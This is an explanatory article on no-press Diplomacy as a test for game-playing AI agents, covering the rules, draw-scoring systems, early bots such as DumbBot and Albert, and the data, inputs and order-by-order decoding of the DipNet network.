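# No-press Diplomacy as a test for AI agents: from DipNet to Blueprint, BRBot and SearchBot

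## The rules of Diplomacy without negotiation, and how players are scored

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players that Allan B. Calhamer developed in 1959. Each player controls one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War and tries to take over most of the continent. All armies and fleets are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot defeat a lone defender, and players need one another's help. Only one player can win outright, so this cooperation tends not to last. In the ordinary game, called full-press, players spend much of their time in private talks, where they make deals, share information and lie. No-press Diplomacy has the same board and rules but forbids messages, so players can cooperate only through the moves of their pieces.

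Researchers use no-press Diplomacy to test AI agents, meaning programs that play the game on their own. In 2019 and 2020 they built DipNet, then Blueprint, BRBot and SearchBot, all of which learned from records of games between people. Understanding their results requires some knowledge of the rules, two ways to score a draw, and a few terms from machine learning and game theory.

### The board and the game year

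The map divides Europe and its seas into 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power can maintain one unit (an army or a fleet) for each centre it controls. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the official rulebook, gives Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey three centres and three units each at the start, and Russia four of each. The other twelve centres start empty. Players draw their powers at random, and nothing after that depends on chance. Here, "power" always means the country, and "player" means the person or program controlling it.

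*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced DipNet, divides the game year into five phases: spring movement, spring retreat, autumn movement, autumn retreat and winter adjustment.

In a movement phase, each of the seven players secretly writes one order for each of their units. The players then reveal their orders together, and the rules determine what happens. Each player has to guess what the other six will order and can't react to their moves until the next turn. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind Blueprint, BRBot and SearchBot, calls the full set of orders that one player gives in a turn an *action*. A player with many units has far too many possible actions for any program to check one by one.

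A unit that loses its province to an attacker must then retreat to a neighbouring one. It can't enter an occupied province, the province the attacker came from, or one that a standoff left empty that turn. If it has nowhere to go, it leaves the board.

Centres change hands only at the end of the autumn turn, so passing through one in spring doesn't capture it. A power gains a centre by having a unit there when autumn ends, and keeps it after the unit leaves, until another power's unit ends an autumn there. In winter, players with more units than centres remove the extra units, and players with fewer build new ones to make up the difference. A power can build only in the centres it started with, and only if it still controls them and they are empty. Germany, for instance, can build only in Berlin, Kiel and Munich.

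### The four orders

A unit ordered to *hold* stays in place, as does any unit without a valid order. A *move* sends a unit to a neighbouring province, and a move into an occupied province is an attack. Armies can occupy only land provinces, while fleets can occupy only seas and coastal provinces.

A *convoy* lets a fleet at sea carry an army from one coast to another in a single turn. In the rulebook's simplest example, a fleet in the North Sea takes an English army from London to Norway. Fleets can also form a chain, even if they belong to different players. In another example, an English army reaches Tunis with the help of a French fleet in the western Mediterranean.

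Most of the game depends on *support*, an order in which a unit gives up its own move to add its strength to another unit's attack or defense. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* (2023) summarize the arithmetic as a "rule of one": each province holds one unit, each unit gets one order, and each unit has a strength of one unless another supports it. An attack succeeds only if it is stronger than whatever opposes it. If the strengths are equal, the units bounce, meaning they all stay where they were.

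A unit can give support only in a province it could move into itself. Support for a move must name that exact move, and if the other unit does something else, the support is wasted. A player can support anybody's unit without asking, and the owner can't refuse. Allies in a full-press game would settle the details beforehand, but in a no-press game a player who wants to help a neighbour has to guess which order the neighbour is about to write.

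An enemy can also *cut* support by attacking the supporting unit. The attack doesn't have to succeed, but it must come from somewhere other than the province the support is aimed at.

### A clash over Burgundy

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example of how these orders interact. France has armies in Paris and Marseille, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Piedmont. Burgundy, which borders Paris, Marseille and Munich, is empty.

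France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy. If the German army in Munich holds, the French army moves in. If Germany has also ordered its army to Burgundy, the two armies bounce because they have equal strength, and Burgundy stays empty.

If France expected this and ordered its army in Marseille to support the move from Paris, the French attack would have a strength of two against Germany's one, so the army from Paris would take Burgundy and the German army would stay in Munich.

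Now suppose Italy also orders its army in Piedmont to Marseille. The attack can't take Marseille, because one attacker faces one defender, but it cuts the support Marseille was giving Paris. Paris is back to a strength of one, and the two armies trying to enter Burgundy bounce as before. Germany needed Italy's help to keep France out, but in a no-press game the two could not discuss it. Italy had to work out on its own that France would probably support the move, and decide that stopping it was worth using its army's order for the turn.

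Players sometimes want a bounce, in which units trying to enter the same province block each other. In his master's thesis, also titled *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette (2019) points out that France can order its armies in Paris and Marseille to Burgundy. If nobody interferes, both armies stay where they are and together guard all three provinces.

The thesis also lists signals that players have developed to communicate without words. Italy can offer Austria peace by ordering its army in Venice to support the Austrian unit in Trieste, and Austria can understand the offer even if its unit moves away and the support has no effect. Supporting a move that a neighbour didn't make suggests that the neighbour make it next turn. Other signals use impossible orders. A player may propose a draw by ordering convoys to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Russia may tell France to attack England by ordering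 its army in St Petersburg to support a French move from Paris to London, which the map doesn't allow. These signals work only on platforms that display impossible orders. Paquette argues that computer games should discard such orders to make experiments easier to reproduce, which leaves agents with only the signals they can send through legal orders.

### How a game ends, and what a draw is worth

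A power that controls 18 of the 34 centres wins. When one power pulls ahead, the others commonly stop fighting each other and hold it back until everyone still in the game agrees to a draw. About 60% of the games in Paquette and colleagues' large collection of online games ended in draws, so how draws are scored has a large effect on any player's average score.

Under the official rules, survivors share a draw equally. Tournament players call this draw-size scoring. *Draw Size Scoring (DSS)* (2020), part of a blog series on tournament systems, explains that a sole winner takes all the points, the players in a draw split them evenly, and everyone else gets nothing. The main alternative is sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player's share is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all the players' squared counts.

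If a game ends with one power eliminated and the others on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 centres, the squares add up to 100 + 64 + 36 + 25 + 9 + 4 = 238, so the leader gets 100/238, or 42.0%. Under draw-size scoring, the leader gets one sixth.

| Centres at the draw | Sum-of-squares score | Draw-size score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.0% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 26.9% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 16.7% |
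| 3 | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| 0 (eliminated) | 0% | 0% |

Each scoring system also changes how people play. Under draw-size scoring, the leader in this game gains nothing by going from 10 centres to 11. But if the power with two centres is eliminated, the five remaining players' scores each rise from 16.7% to 20%, so strong players have a reason to gang up on weak ones. Brandon Fogel, writing in the hobby magazine Diplomacy World (2020), calls this a common criticism of the system.

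Sum-of-squares scoring gives stronger powers more reason to fight for an extra centre. If the leader takes one centre from the smallest power, the leader's share rises from 42.0% to 47.3%, while the smallest power has only 1.7% to lose. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a forum thread on the playing site webDiplomacy, a player complains that players with one or two centres have hardly any reason to fight on, while strong ones squabble over centres of no strategic use. The blog article *Supply Centre Scoring (SCS)* (2020) favours squares because they produce fewer ties and fewer dull games, though its author thinks the method "exaggerates small gaps between powers". In the table, for example, the leader has a quarter more centres than the runner-up but over 50% more points.

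Research papers don't all use the same scoring rule. Gray and colleagues use sum-of-squares, except in online games against people, where the human host chose the system. Anthony and colleagues give 1 point for a win, or split it equally among the survivors if nobody has won after about 80 game years. An agent that is good at reaching ten centres and holding them would look strong under sum-of-squares but ordinary under equal shares. Comparing percentages from the two papers therefore requires some care.

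Games between agents also need a cut-off, since a deadlock could last for ever. Gray and colleagues declared a draw if no agent had won by 1935 in the game's calendar, 34 years after the start.

### One agent against six

Diplomacy has seven players, so comparing two agents requires deciding who fills the other five seats. Researchers usually use 1v6 games, in which one copy of agent A plays six copies of agent B, and report A's average score over many games.

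The benchmark for that average is 1/7, about 14.3%, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and seven identical agents would average equal shares. An average above 14.3% means that A does better against six Bs than another B would. If A averages 30%, the six Bs share the other 70%, an average of about 11.7% each.

Anthony and colleagues give two reasons for the format. It resembles the way people play, since each person controls one power and wants to do well against the other players. It also tests whether a newcomer with a different strategy could invade a population in which everyone plays alike, a question from evolutionary biology. One copy of agent A playing six copies of agent B faces a different style of play than one B playing six As, so one result can't be inferred from the other, and a careful comparison reports both.

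The format works only if the agents take turns at different powers, because the starting positions are far from equal. The table's shares of games won and lost come from Paquette and colleagues' collection, where "defeated" excludes players who were still on the board when another player won. The average scores come from Gray and colleagues, who applied sum-of-squares scoring to past games on webDiplomacy.

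| Power | Won | Defeated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4.3% | 48.1% | 11.0% |
| England | 4.6% | 29.1% | 12.6% |
| France | 6.1% | 25.7% | 16.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 40.4% | 15.0% |
| Italy | 3.6% | 40.2% | 11.6% |
| Russia | 6.6% | 39.8% | 14.8% |
| Turkey | 7.2% | 26.0% | 18.2% |

Turkey sits in a corner of the map, while Austria sits in the middle with neighbours on every side. An average human player who always got Turkey would score nearly four percentage points above 14.3%, and an equally skilled player who always got Austria would score more than three points below it. Anthony and colleagues therefore assign the agent's power at random for each game. This evens out the imbalance over thousands of games, but may not over a hundred or so. For their games against people, Gray and colleagues also calculated a score that gives each power equal weight. Paquette and colleagues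 did not adjust for the imbalance in their evaluation, as they note in an appendix.

### Terms from machine learning and game theory

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in any position. The policy that Gray and colleagues trained on human games gave one opening for Turkey a probability of about 62%: the fleet in Ankara moves to the Black Sea, the army in Constantinople to Bulgaria, and the army in Smyrna to Constantinople. It gave another 25% to the same opening but with the Smyrna army moving to Armenia, on Russia's border.

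A *value function* estimates each player's final score from a given position. In one run from the opening position, Gray and colleagues' program predicted 21.6% for France and 6.6% for Russia, while people average 14.8% with Russia. The program's estimates depend on how it assumes everyone will play the rest of the game.

*Imitation learning*, also called supervised learning or behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict the moves people made in recorded games. For example, from many positions with a French army in Paris, the policy learns how often people moved that army to Burgundy, and in what circumstances. It picks up bad habits as well as good ones because its training doesn't measure whether a move helped.

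*Reinforcement learning* supplies that measure. The program plays, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions with good results become more likely. For instance, if a French army takes Spain in the autumn, the reward might be one point for the extra centre. Paquette's thesis explains that this is hard in Diplomacy because a game has many turns with several orders in each, and it takes a huge number of games to work out which orders led to the win.

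*Self-play* is a common way to get so many games. One policy chooses the orders for all seven powers and learns from all seven results. For example, when it plays Germany and attacks France, it is playing against a copy of itself.

The last two terms come from game theory, and Burgundy will do for both. Say that Paris is certain to move there, and that Marseille can either support it or go off and take Spain. Munich can either contest Burgundy or do something useful elsewhere. With made-up values of 2 points to France for Burgundy, 1 for Spain, and a loss of 1 if Munich's army is free to act elsewhere, France's results look like this:

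| | Munich moves to Burgundy | Munich goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Marseille supports Paris | 2 | 1 |
| Marseille goes to Spain | 1 | 2 |

A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against opponents whose policies stay fixed. If Germany always contests Burgundy, France's best response is always to support, which earns 2 points each time. The same policy can do poorly against a different opponent. If Germany notices and sends Munich elsewhere, France gets only 1 point and would have done better to go to Spain. A measure called exploitability is based on how much a best responder can gain against a fixed policy.

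An *equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing theirs alone. If Germany's loss is France's gain, the only equilibrium in this small game is for both to choose by coin toss. France then averages 1.5 points whatever Marseille does, and Germany loses 1.5 whatever Munich does, so neither gains by switching. A good Diplomacy player likewise has to be somewhat unpredictable, because an opponent who can foresee their orders can choose the reply that beats them. SearchBot looks for an approximate equilibrium on every turn, using a repeated procedure called regret matching.

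In a game between two players with opposed interests, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player a minimum average result. France can toss its coin and average at least 1.5, whatever Germany does. This guarantee does not hold with seven players. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy alone, but two players can change together, as Germany and Italy did over Burgundy, and leave France worse off.

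## Why researchers took up the game, and the programs written before 2019

Researchers took up Diplomacy largely because of that missing guarantee. By 2019, programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and two-player poker. Each is a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins, the other loses. In such games a program can become very strong just by playing against itself.

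Anthony and colleagues mention that two-player zero-sum games also have interchangeable equilibria. If a game has several, a player can use any of them and still get the guaranteed minimum, without knowing which one the opponent has picked. A program can therefore work out its strategy in advance and use it against a stranger.

Self-play alone no longer works once players have something to gain from each other. In driving, for example, everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right, but a mixture of the two causes crashes. A program trained only with copies of itself could settle on either side, and it would have no way to learn which side people use. Diplomacy players also have conventions, such as what they take a support order to mean. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning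 and Planning* that self-play alone is not enough in games that involve cooperating with people.

Anthony and colleagues distinguish Diplomacy from poker with more than two players, at which a program beat human experts in 2019. They argue that poker players often fold early, leaving two people to contest the hand, and that the rules forbid collusion, whereas in Diplomacy two-player situations are rare and alliances are essential. Paquette and colleagues consider the card game Hanabi the closest existing benchmark to no-press Diplomacy, but Hanabi players all win or lose together, so they never have a reason to betray one another.

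### Simultaneous moves and a huge number of orders

Older game programs relied on minimax, which draws a tree of all the moves and replies and works backwards from the end, assuming that each side picks its best option. Loeb, who ran a Diplomacy programming project in the 1990s, notes that minimax can in theory play any two-player game perfectly if the players take turns and nothing depends on chance. Diplomacy involves no chance, but it has more than two players, and they give their orders simultaneously. They therefore have no opposing move to reply to, and predictable play is easy to counter, as it was over Burgundy. Anthony and colleagues found that their own trained agents were easier to exploit when they played less randomly.

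Diplomacy also appeals to researchers because it has no dice. In Risk, a player can lose a sound attack to a bad roll, but in Diplomacy all the uncertainty comes from the other players, so an agent that could predict their orders would know exactly what position would result. Judging that position is harder, because counting centres isn't enough. Paquette's thesis points out that a player close to elimination but with strong allies may still survive and share in a draw.

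Diplomacy also has far more possible orders than earlier games. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, according to Paquette and colleagues. At that rate, a player with five units has about 12 million possible actions, and a player with ten has about 140 trillion.

Anthony and colleagues replayed 21,831 no-press games between people and counted the legal orders on every turn. They estimate that the seven players' orders can be combined in between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ ways per turn. The first turn is near the low end, because only 22 units are on the board and each has about ten legal orders. The median for movement phases was about 6 × 10⁴⁵. A chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves. The estimated number of possible move sequences in a whole game is about 10⁹⁰⁰ for Diplomacy and 10¹²³ for chess.

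These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, since many combinations lead to the same position. If a unit supports a move that nobody makes, for example, the result is the same as if it had held. But a program still needs a way to shortlist sensible orders before it can compare them. The agents of 2020 got their shortlists from policies trained on human games.

### What is left when nobody can talk

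Without messages, a player mainly has to coordinate their own units and predict what the six other players will order. Paquette and colleagues chose no-press Diplomacy so their agent could learn how the game works without also having to learn a human language.

Hobby programmers had already made the same choice. In *Diplomacy World Interview with David Norman*, Burgess asked whether they were working mainly on tactics. Norman, who had written several programs himself, described two theories. In the first, a program has to understand tactics before it can tell where cooperation would help, and negotiation can then build on that understanding. In the second, a player's agreements with neighbours come first and determine the tactics. Most of the programmers followed the first theory and expected negotiation to come more easily once their programs played no-press well.

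Players in a no-press game still have some communication, because they can use supports and impossible orders as signals, as in the examples of Italy's offer to Austria and the convoys to Switzerland. Paquette's thesis adds that they can declare war by moving units into threatening positions, and suggest a draw by declining to build units they are entitled to.

All of these signals have drawbacks. A unit that supports a neighbour's army can't do anything else that turn, and every player sees the order, including the one it is aimed against. Their meaning isn't always clear either. If Germany supports a French move that France didn't make, France might expect Germany to repeat the support on the next turn, but the thesis notes that players often don't.

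To find out how much players help one another, Paquette and colleagues counted support orders. They define two ratios:

- Cross-power support ratio = supports for other players' units ÷ all supports
- Effective ratio = effective cross-power supports ÷ all cross-power supports

A cross-power support is effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it. For games between people, the table gives the share of support orders that went to another player and the share of those that were effective. The last column multiplies the two to give the number of effective cross-power supports per 1,000 support orders.

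| Type of game | Cross-power support ratio | Effective ratio | Effective cross-power supports per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% | 14 |
| Full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |

People try to support each other about equally often whether or not they can send private messages, but when they can, their support is three times as likely to matter. This makes sense, because a player without messages has to guess which move to support. Judging by these figures, successful joint attacks and defenses are a small part of no-press play, and an agent could do well mainly by handling its own units skilfully and anticipating other players' moves.

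The ratios miss much of the cooperation, though. If two neighbours leave their common border empty and each attack somebody else, they are cooperating without any support orders. Italy's support for the Austrian unit in Trieste counts as ineffective if nobody attacks Trieste, even if it leads to years of peace. Full-press players can write a message instead, so the 7.7% probably understates how well no-press players cooperate. The ratios are still useful for comparing agents, and Paquette and colleagues used them to show that self-play made DipNet help other powers more often but less effectively.

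### Objections to the game as a test

Diplomacy lets researchers study cooperation even though the seven players' scores always add up to the same total. Gray and colleagues describe the game as zero-sum, but this is true only of all seven players together. Two players can both gain at the expense of a third, and Anthony and colleagues consider it a key skill to find ways for both sides to benefit when dealing with each of the other players, wherever possible.

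I think this reply succeeds only in part.

Any gain two allies make in Diplomacy comes from another player. Gray and colleagues compare the game to business negotiations, politics and traffic, but drivers who cooperate to avoid a jam can all get home sooner. Diplomacy is therefore a better model of coalitions against a rival than of cooperation that benefits everyone.

The game is also much simpler than real negotiation. Anthony and colleagues call it "a very abstract game", comparable to chess or checkers, and doubt that anyone could reduce a real situation to its terms. Diplomacy players know all the rules and can see the whole board between turns, while real negotiators often don't know what the other side has or wants. Anthony and colleagues raise this point when discussing possible misuse of their work. It is reassuring in that context, but it also means that a strong Diplomacy agent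 wouldn't necessarily be good at negotiating a contract. The researchers expect their methods to carry over mainly to problems that a computer can simulate accurately, and mention controlling fleets of robots as a possible example.

A further objection, specific to the no-press game, is that an agent's score can't measure its skill at communicating, because it never has to persuade anybody. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues argue in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that the best Diplomacy players master communication as well as tactics, and that this is why the game attracted AI researchers. They studied Cicero, a 2022 agent that plays full-press, and tried to separate its skill at communicating from its excellent strategy. The best defense of the no-press variant is that it was already hard enough. In 2020, Anthony and colleagues still described no-press programs as far weaker than human players.

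### From Diplomat to DAIDE

Diplomat, one of the earliest research programs for the game, was designed to negotiate. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann presented it in *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment* (1988). It could propose plans to other powers and answer their proposals, and it had to decide which of its goals to explain to possible allies and which to hide. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) describes five modules organized like a government, including a Prime Minister, a Foreign Office and an intelligence service. Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann stress that Diplomat had to negotiate without a mediator and with partners who might break their promises, and report that it did so successfully with people.

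Other programs had less success. Norman, in *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project*, recalls that the program from Loeb's project played several no-press games and managed a three-way draw in one. Hasbro's commercial version of Diplomacy, released in 2000, had trouble capturing Norway as England in the first year, a routine opening.

Hobbyists' programs were also hard to test, because a person had to type in the results of each turn and pass on the program's orders. Norman's project, DAIDE, began in 2002 and removed this obstacle with a server that runs the game. Programs connect to it over the internet and send their orders directly. DAIDE also has an artificial language for negotiation, with levels from 0 to 130. Level 0 is no-press, level 10 allows offers of peace or alliance, level 20 allows proposals about specific moves, and at level 130 programs can discuss nearly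 anything about the game.

By the time of Burgess's interview, nine programmers had written ten bots for DAIDE, seven of which could play only no-press. The bots could play tournaments of about 2,000 games. None of them could agree to a draw, so almost every game continued until somebody won, and the server usually stopped the rest after 50 game years without a centre changing hands. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the bots would do against people, who draw most of their games.

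### How DumbBot chooses its orders

Norman wrote DumbBot in 15 hours, and it became a standard opponent for later programs. Dave de Jonge worked out its method from the source code and explains it in detail in *Optimizing a Diplomacy Bot Using Genetic Algorithms* (2010).

DumbBot starts by giving each power a size, which depends on its number of centres, c:

size = c² + 4c + 16

DumbBot assigns a size of 37 to a power with three centres and 156 to a power with ten. The value of attacking a rival's centre is its owner's size, so the strongest power's centres are the most valuable targets. The value of defending one of DumbBot's own centres is the size of the strongest power that could attack that centre. DumbBot weights attack over defence by 7 to 3 in spring and 6 to 4 in autumn.

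DumbBot then spreads these values across the map, because a province without a centre would otherwise be worth nothing, even next to several centres. It adds each province's value to those of its neighbours and divides by five, because a province has about four neighbours on average. It does this nine times, so that even distant centres have some influence, and then adds up the results, giving little weight to the later rounds. In autumn, when centres change hands, a province's own value has ten times the weight of the first round of spreading. In spring the weights are reversed, since a unit beside a centre is well placed to capture it in autumn.

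Finally, DumbBot adds 1,000 points for each of its own units next to the province and subtracts 1,000 for each unit the best-placed rival has next to it. This is meant to stop DumbBot from attacking where it is outnumbered, but de Jonge found these adjustments much too small. If DumbBot has one unit next to a centre and a rival has four, the centre loses a net 3,000 points, while in autumn a centre belonging to a power of size 37 is worth over 22 million.

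Each unit then heads for the most valuable province it can reach, or stays where it is if that is best. To make the bot less predictable, Norman had it sometimes choose the next-best province. According to the formula in de Jonge's analysis, it does so half the time if the two values are equal, a quarter of the time if the second is 5% lower, and never if the second is at least 10% lower. If another of DumbBot's units is already going to the chosen province, the unit either supports that move or goes elsewhere. Units that don't move support others where they can.

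This is enough to produce sensible-looking moves, but DumbBot doesn't predict what its opponents will do. It evaluates each move as if it were sure to succeed and the opposing units would stay where they are. It also doesn't plan beyond the current turn. Because it chooses orders for one unit at a time, it can't deliberately bounce two of its own armies to guard three provinces, a trick that new players learn. Since it usually goes for the most valuable province, an opponent who understands its priorities can often predict and block its moves.

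Norman told Burgess that beating six DumbBots was extremely easy as England, France, Italy or Turkey. It was harder as Austria or Germany, because the bots tended to attack from all sides. DumbBot once won a four-player variant against three people, which Norman believed was the first time any program had won a game against humans. The three knew which power was the bot, and each apparently decided to defeat the other two humans first and leave DumbBot for last.

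### Albert, and why people could still beat it

Later programs addressed some of these weaknesses. DipBlue, from 2015, negotiates and tracks how much it can trust other powers. It was built for DipGame, a research platform from Barcelona that is compatible with DAIDE. De Jonge's D-Brane searches through combinations of orders using branch and bound, a method that discards a group of options once it is clear that none can beat the best one found so far. But when Paquette and colleagues looked for the strongest existing no-press program in 2019, they chose Albert, by the hobbyist Jason van Hal.

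Unlike DumbBot, Albert tries to predict its opponents. In *About the AI*, van Hal explains that it looks for every power's best moves and repeatedly adjusts the probability that each power will choose a particular set of orders. In the Burgundy example, if Germany seems likely to contest the province, France becomes more likely to support its own move there. That makes the German move less attractive and therefore less likely, which in turn affects France's choice. These calculations typically took Albert 5 to 10 seconds a turn. SearchBot's equilibrium search later worked in a broadly similar way, but with a policy learned from people.

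Albert can also form alliances without messages. Van Hal's release notes, *Albert v6.0 Date (Mar 2013)*, describe how this developed. Early versions were in effect at war with everyone. Version 3 began to build trust with other powers, and treated another power's move into a province that bordered only Albert's centres as an act of war. Van Hal added a setting to turn alliances off, for players who felt that alliances made Albert "too easy to manipulate".

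Many of the later changes dealt with betrayal. Version 4 fixed a bug that kept Albert from recognizing when an ally attacked by convoy. Version 5.5 made Albert check whether a power was applying pressure that might lead to a betrayal, and version 5.7 added a penalty for leaving centres exposed to allies. Before then, a human could presumably become Albert's ally, wait for its units to leave, and take the centres behind them.

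In 2009, van Hal invited people to play no-press games against six copies of Albert version 4. According to *Albert Version 4.0 Human Challenge (Concluded June 2009)*, nine people played 106 games, most with about ten years' experience. The humans won 58 games (55%), the six Alberts won 45 between them, and three were draws. If the humans had been no better than Albert, they would have won about one game in seven.

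This was a small group, and van Hal noticed that some people beat Albert much more easily than others, which he attributed to playing style more than experience. Unlike in an ordinary game, the players had the advantage of knowing that all six opponents were the same program, while the Alberts couldn't identify which power was the human. Several people played more than seven games, so they had time to learn how it played. Anthony and colleagues observe that people can exploit the older Diplomacy programs after only a few games. A program with hand-written rules doesn't learn from its defeats, so a trick that works once is likely to work again until the programmer notices it.

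Van Hal kept improving Albert until at least 2013, when he released version 6. DipNet beat that version in 2019 with a policy learned from human games.

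## DipNet, 2019: learning from 150,000 human games

Paquette and colleagues in Montreal and Michigan built DipNet by training a neural network on records of human games. They wrote no rules about which provinces matter or when to trust a neighbour. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually so that the network's outputs come closer to the orders people gave in each position. To play, DipNet estimates which orders a person would be likely to give and picks among them.

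### The human games

Paquette negotiated with an outside website for access to the games, converted them to a standard format and replayed them to check their quality. The collection contains 156,468 games without the players' names.

| Type of game | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full-press, with the messages removed | 105,266 | 67.3% |
| No-press | 33,279 | 21.3% |
| Played on other maps | 16,633 | 10.6% |
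| Public messages only | 1,290 | 0.8% |

Other researchers can request the games by email. They have to summarize the purpose of their research and sign a confidentiality agreement, because the games come from real users of a website.

DipNet plays only no-press Diplomacy, but just about a fifth of its training games are no-press. A reviewer of Paquette and colleagues' paper pointed out this mismatch and suggested telling the network which rules each game used or training it more on the no-press games. In a full-press game, France might support a German attack because the two agreed on it in private. The training data includes the support order but not the messages, so the network could learn to count on help that nobody has arranged. Still, according to Paquette's thesis, the network did best when it learned from both kinds of game. Moving and supporting units works the same way in both,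 so the extra examples presumably helped more than the mismatch hurt.

According to the thesis, the network learned to copy every player's orders, but Gray and colleagues write that Paquette and colleagues used only the orders of powers that finished with at least seven centres. The difference matters because a network trained on every player also learns the losers' mistakes, but leaving the losers out teaches it little about how they behave.

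The records also contain errors. Anthony and colleagues used the same collection to train their agents and found that 11,364 of the 33,279 no-press games were labelled as using a non-standard map. They dropped these and another 632 games, mostly because no player had reached a minimum number of centres, and kept 21,283. People also abandon online games, and their units then hold for the rest of the game. Anthony and colleagues found that their imitation network had learned to do the same. It sometimes failed to beat opponents that moved at random, because it ordered all its units to hold every turn until the game reached a 50-year limit.

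### What goes into the network

DipNet uses 81 locations, which are the map's 75 provinces plus two separate coasts for each of three provinces. A fleet on Spain's north coast, for example, can't reach all the same places as a fleet on its south coast.

For each location, the network receives 35 numbers, each a zero or a one. They describe the terrain, any unit there and its owner, any unit that has just lost the province and must retreat, whether a player can build or remove a unit there, and who owns the centre, if there is one. When the game begins, for example, Paris has a one for "land", "army", "French unit" and "French centre".

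The network also receives the orders from the last movement phase, in a form meant to show who is helping whom. For example, if France ordered its army in Marseille to support a move from Paris into Burgundy, where a German army stood, the entry for Marseille records a French army supporting France against Germany. If Burgundy were a supply centre, the entry would also include its owner.

DipNet has no other information about the past. In September 2019, webDiplomacy (2019) let its members play against DipNet bots. One member asked on the forum whether a bot would stop treating a player as an ally if that player had supported it all game and then stopped for one turn. An administrator confirmed that it would. Paquette and colleagues argue that the latest orders are enough to infer the relations between powers, and longer histories barely improved their predictions. But this only shows that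 the network can predict most orders without a longer memory. A player who has betrayed DipNet twice could look like any other ally after one friendly turn.

### Sixteen rounds of passing information between neighbours

The numbers for the board then go through 16 graph-convolution blocks, each of which combines every location's numbers with those of its neighbours. In the first block, Paris receives information from Burgundy, and Burgundy receives information from Munich. In the second, some of what came from Munich reaches Paris. If x is the table of numbers, with one row for each location, a block calculates:

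y = BatchNorm(A x W + b)

z = γ ⊙ y + β

new x = ReLU(z) + x

A is a table of which locations border each other, and W and b are weights that the network learns. BatchNorm rescales the results to keep them in a steady range. The second line uses a technique called FiLM, which multiplies each number by γ and adds β (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). Both values depend on which power DipNet is playing and on the season, because the same board should lead to different calculations for Italy than for England, and in autumn, when centres change hands, than in spring. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Where the output is the same size as the input, the block adds the old x back in, so that a location's earlier information isn't lost.

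The previous orders go through 16 separate blocks with their own weights, and the program joins the two results. Each location then has a set of numbers that reflects its own situation and what is happening around it.

The network predicted orders almost as well with fewer than its sixteen blocks. No two locations on the map are more than eight steps apart, and a version with eight blocks predicted 61.2% of orders correctly, compared with 61.3% for the full network. Versions with four and two blocks predicted 61.1% and 60.3%. Most of the information that helps predict a unit's order apparently comes from locations close to the unit.

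The name "graph convolution" is slightly misleading. A true convolution uses the same weights everywhere, but Anthony and colleagues point out that DipNet has separate weights for each location. They did the same in their own network because it gave better results. But what the network learns about attacking Burgundy doesn't carry over to Galicia, and the network would have to learn a new map from scratch.

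### Why DipNet writes its orders one at a time

A support order is useful only if it matches another unit's order, so a program can't choose the two independently. Suppose that half of all French players move the army in Paris to Burgundy with support from the army in Marseille, while the other half move Paris to Picardy and Marseille to Spain. A network that handled each unit separately would give each of the four orders a probability of 50%. In a quarter of its games, Paris would move to Picardy while Marseille supported a move from Paris to Burgundy. In another quarter, Paris would move to Burgundy without support because Marseille had moved to Spain.

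DipNet avoids this by choosing each order in light of the ones it has already chosen. Paquette's thesis explains the method with the chain rule of probability. For France's three units at the start of the game:

p(Brest, Paris, Marseille) = p(Brest) × p(Paris, given Brest) × p(Marseille, given Brest and Paris)

Each of these probabilities also depends on the board. In the made-up example, the probability that Marseille supports a move from Paris to Burgundy rises to 100% once DipNet has ordered that move, and drops to zero if DipNet orders Paris to Picardy instead.

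DipNet writes its orders with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that works through a sequence and carries a memory from each step to the next. At each step, the LSTM combines this memory with the last order it wrote and the numbers for the next unit's location. It goes through the units roughly from the top left of the map to the bottom right so that neighbouring units, which are the most likely to need each other's support, stay close together in the sequence.

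Before choosing an order, DipNet sets the probability of every illegal order to zero, which is called masking. Gray and colleagues put the number of possible orders at over 13,000, but very few are legal for a given unit at a given time. DipNet then draws one of the legal orders at random, weighted by probability. Masking can't prevent legal but useless orders, such as supporting a move that a neighbour doesn't intend to make.

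Paquette and colleagues also tried building each order out of parts, such as "army", "Paris" and "hold". This version predicted 90.6% of the parts correctly but only 60.3% of whole orders, one percentage point less than DipNet. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, gave 60.7%.

### How well it predicts people

Paquette and colleagues tested the network on the last 5% of the games, sorted by identification number. It predicted 61.3% of orders correctly when given the player's real orders for the earlier units, but only 47.5% when it had to rely on its own predictions for those units. A different order early on changes which later orders make sense, so one wrong prediction often leads to others.

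DipNet predicted a player's full action correctly 23.5% of the time. The figure is the same in both tests because a full action counts as correct only if every order is right, in which case the earlier orders DipNet predicted match the real ones. No program could achieve perfect accuracy, since people in the same position often make different choices.

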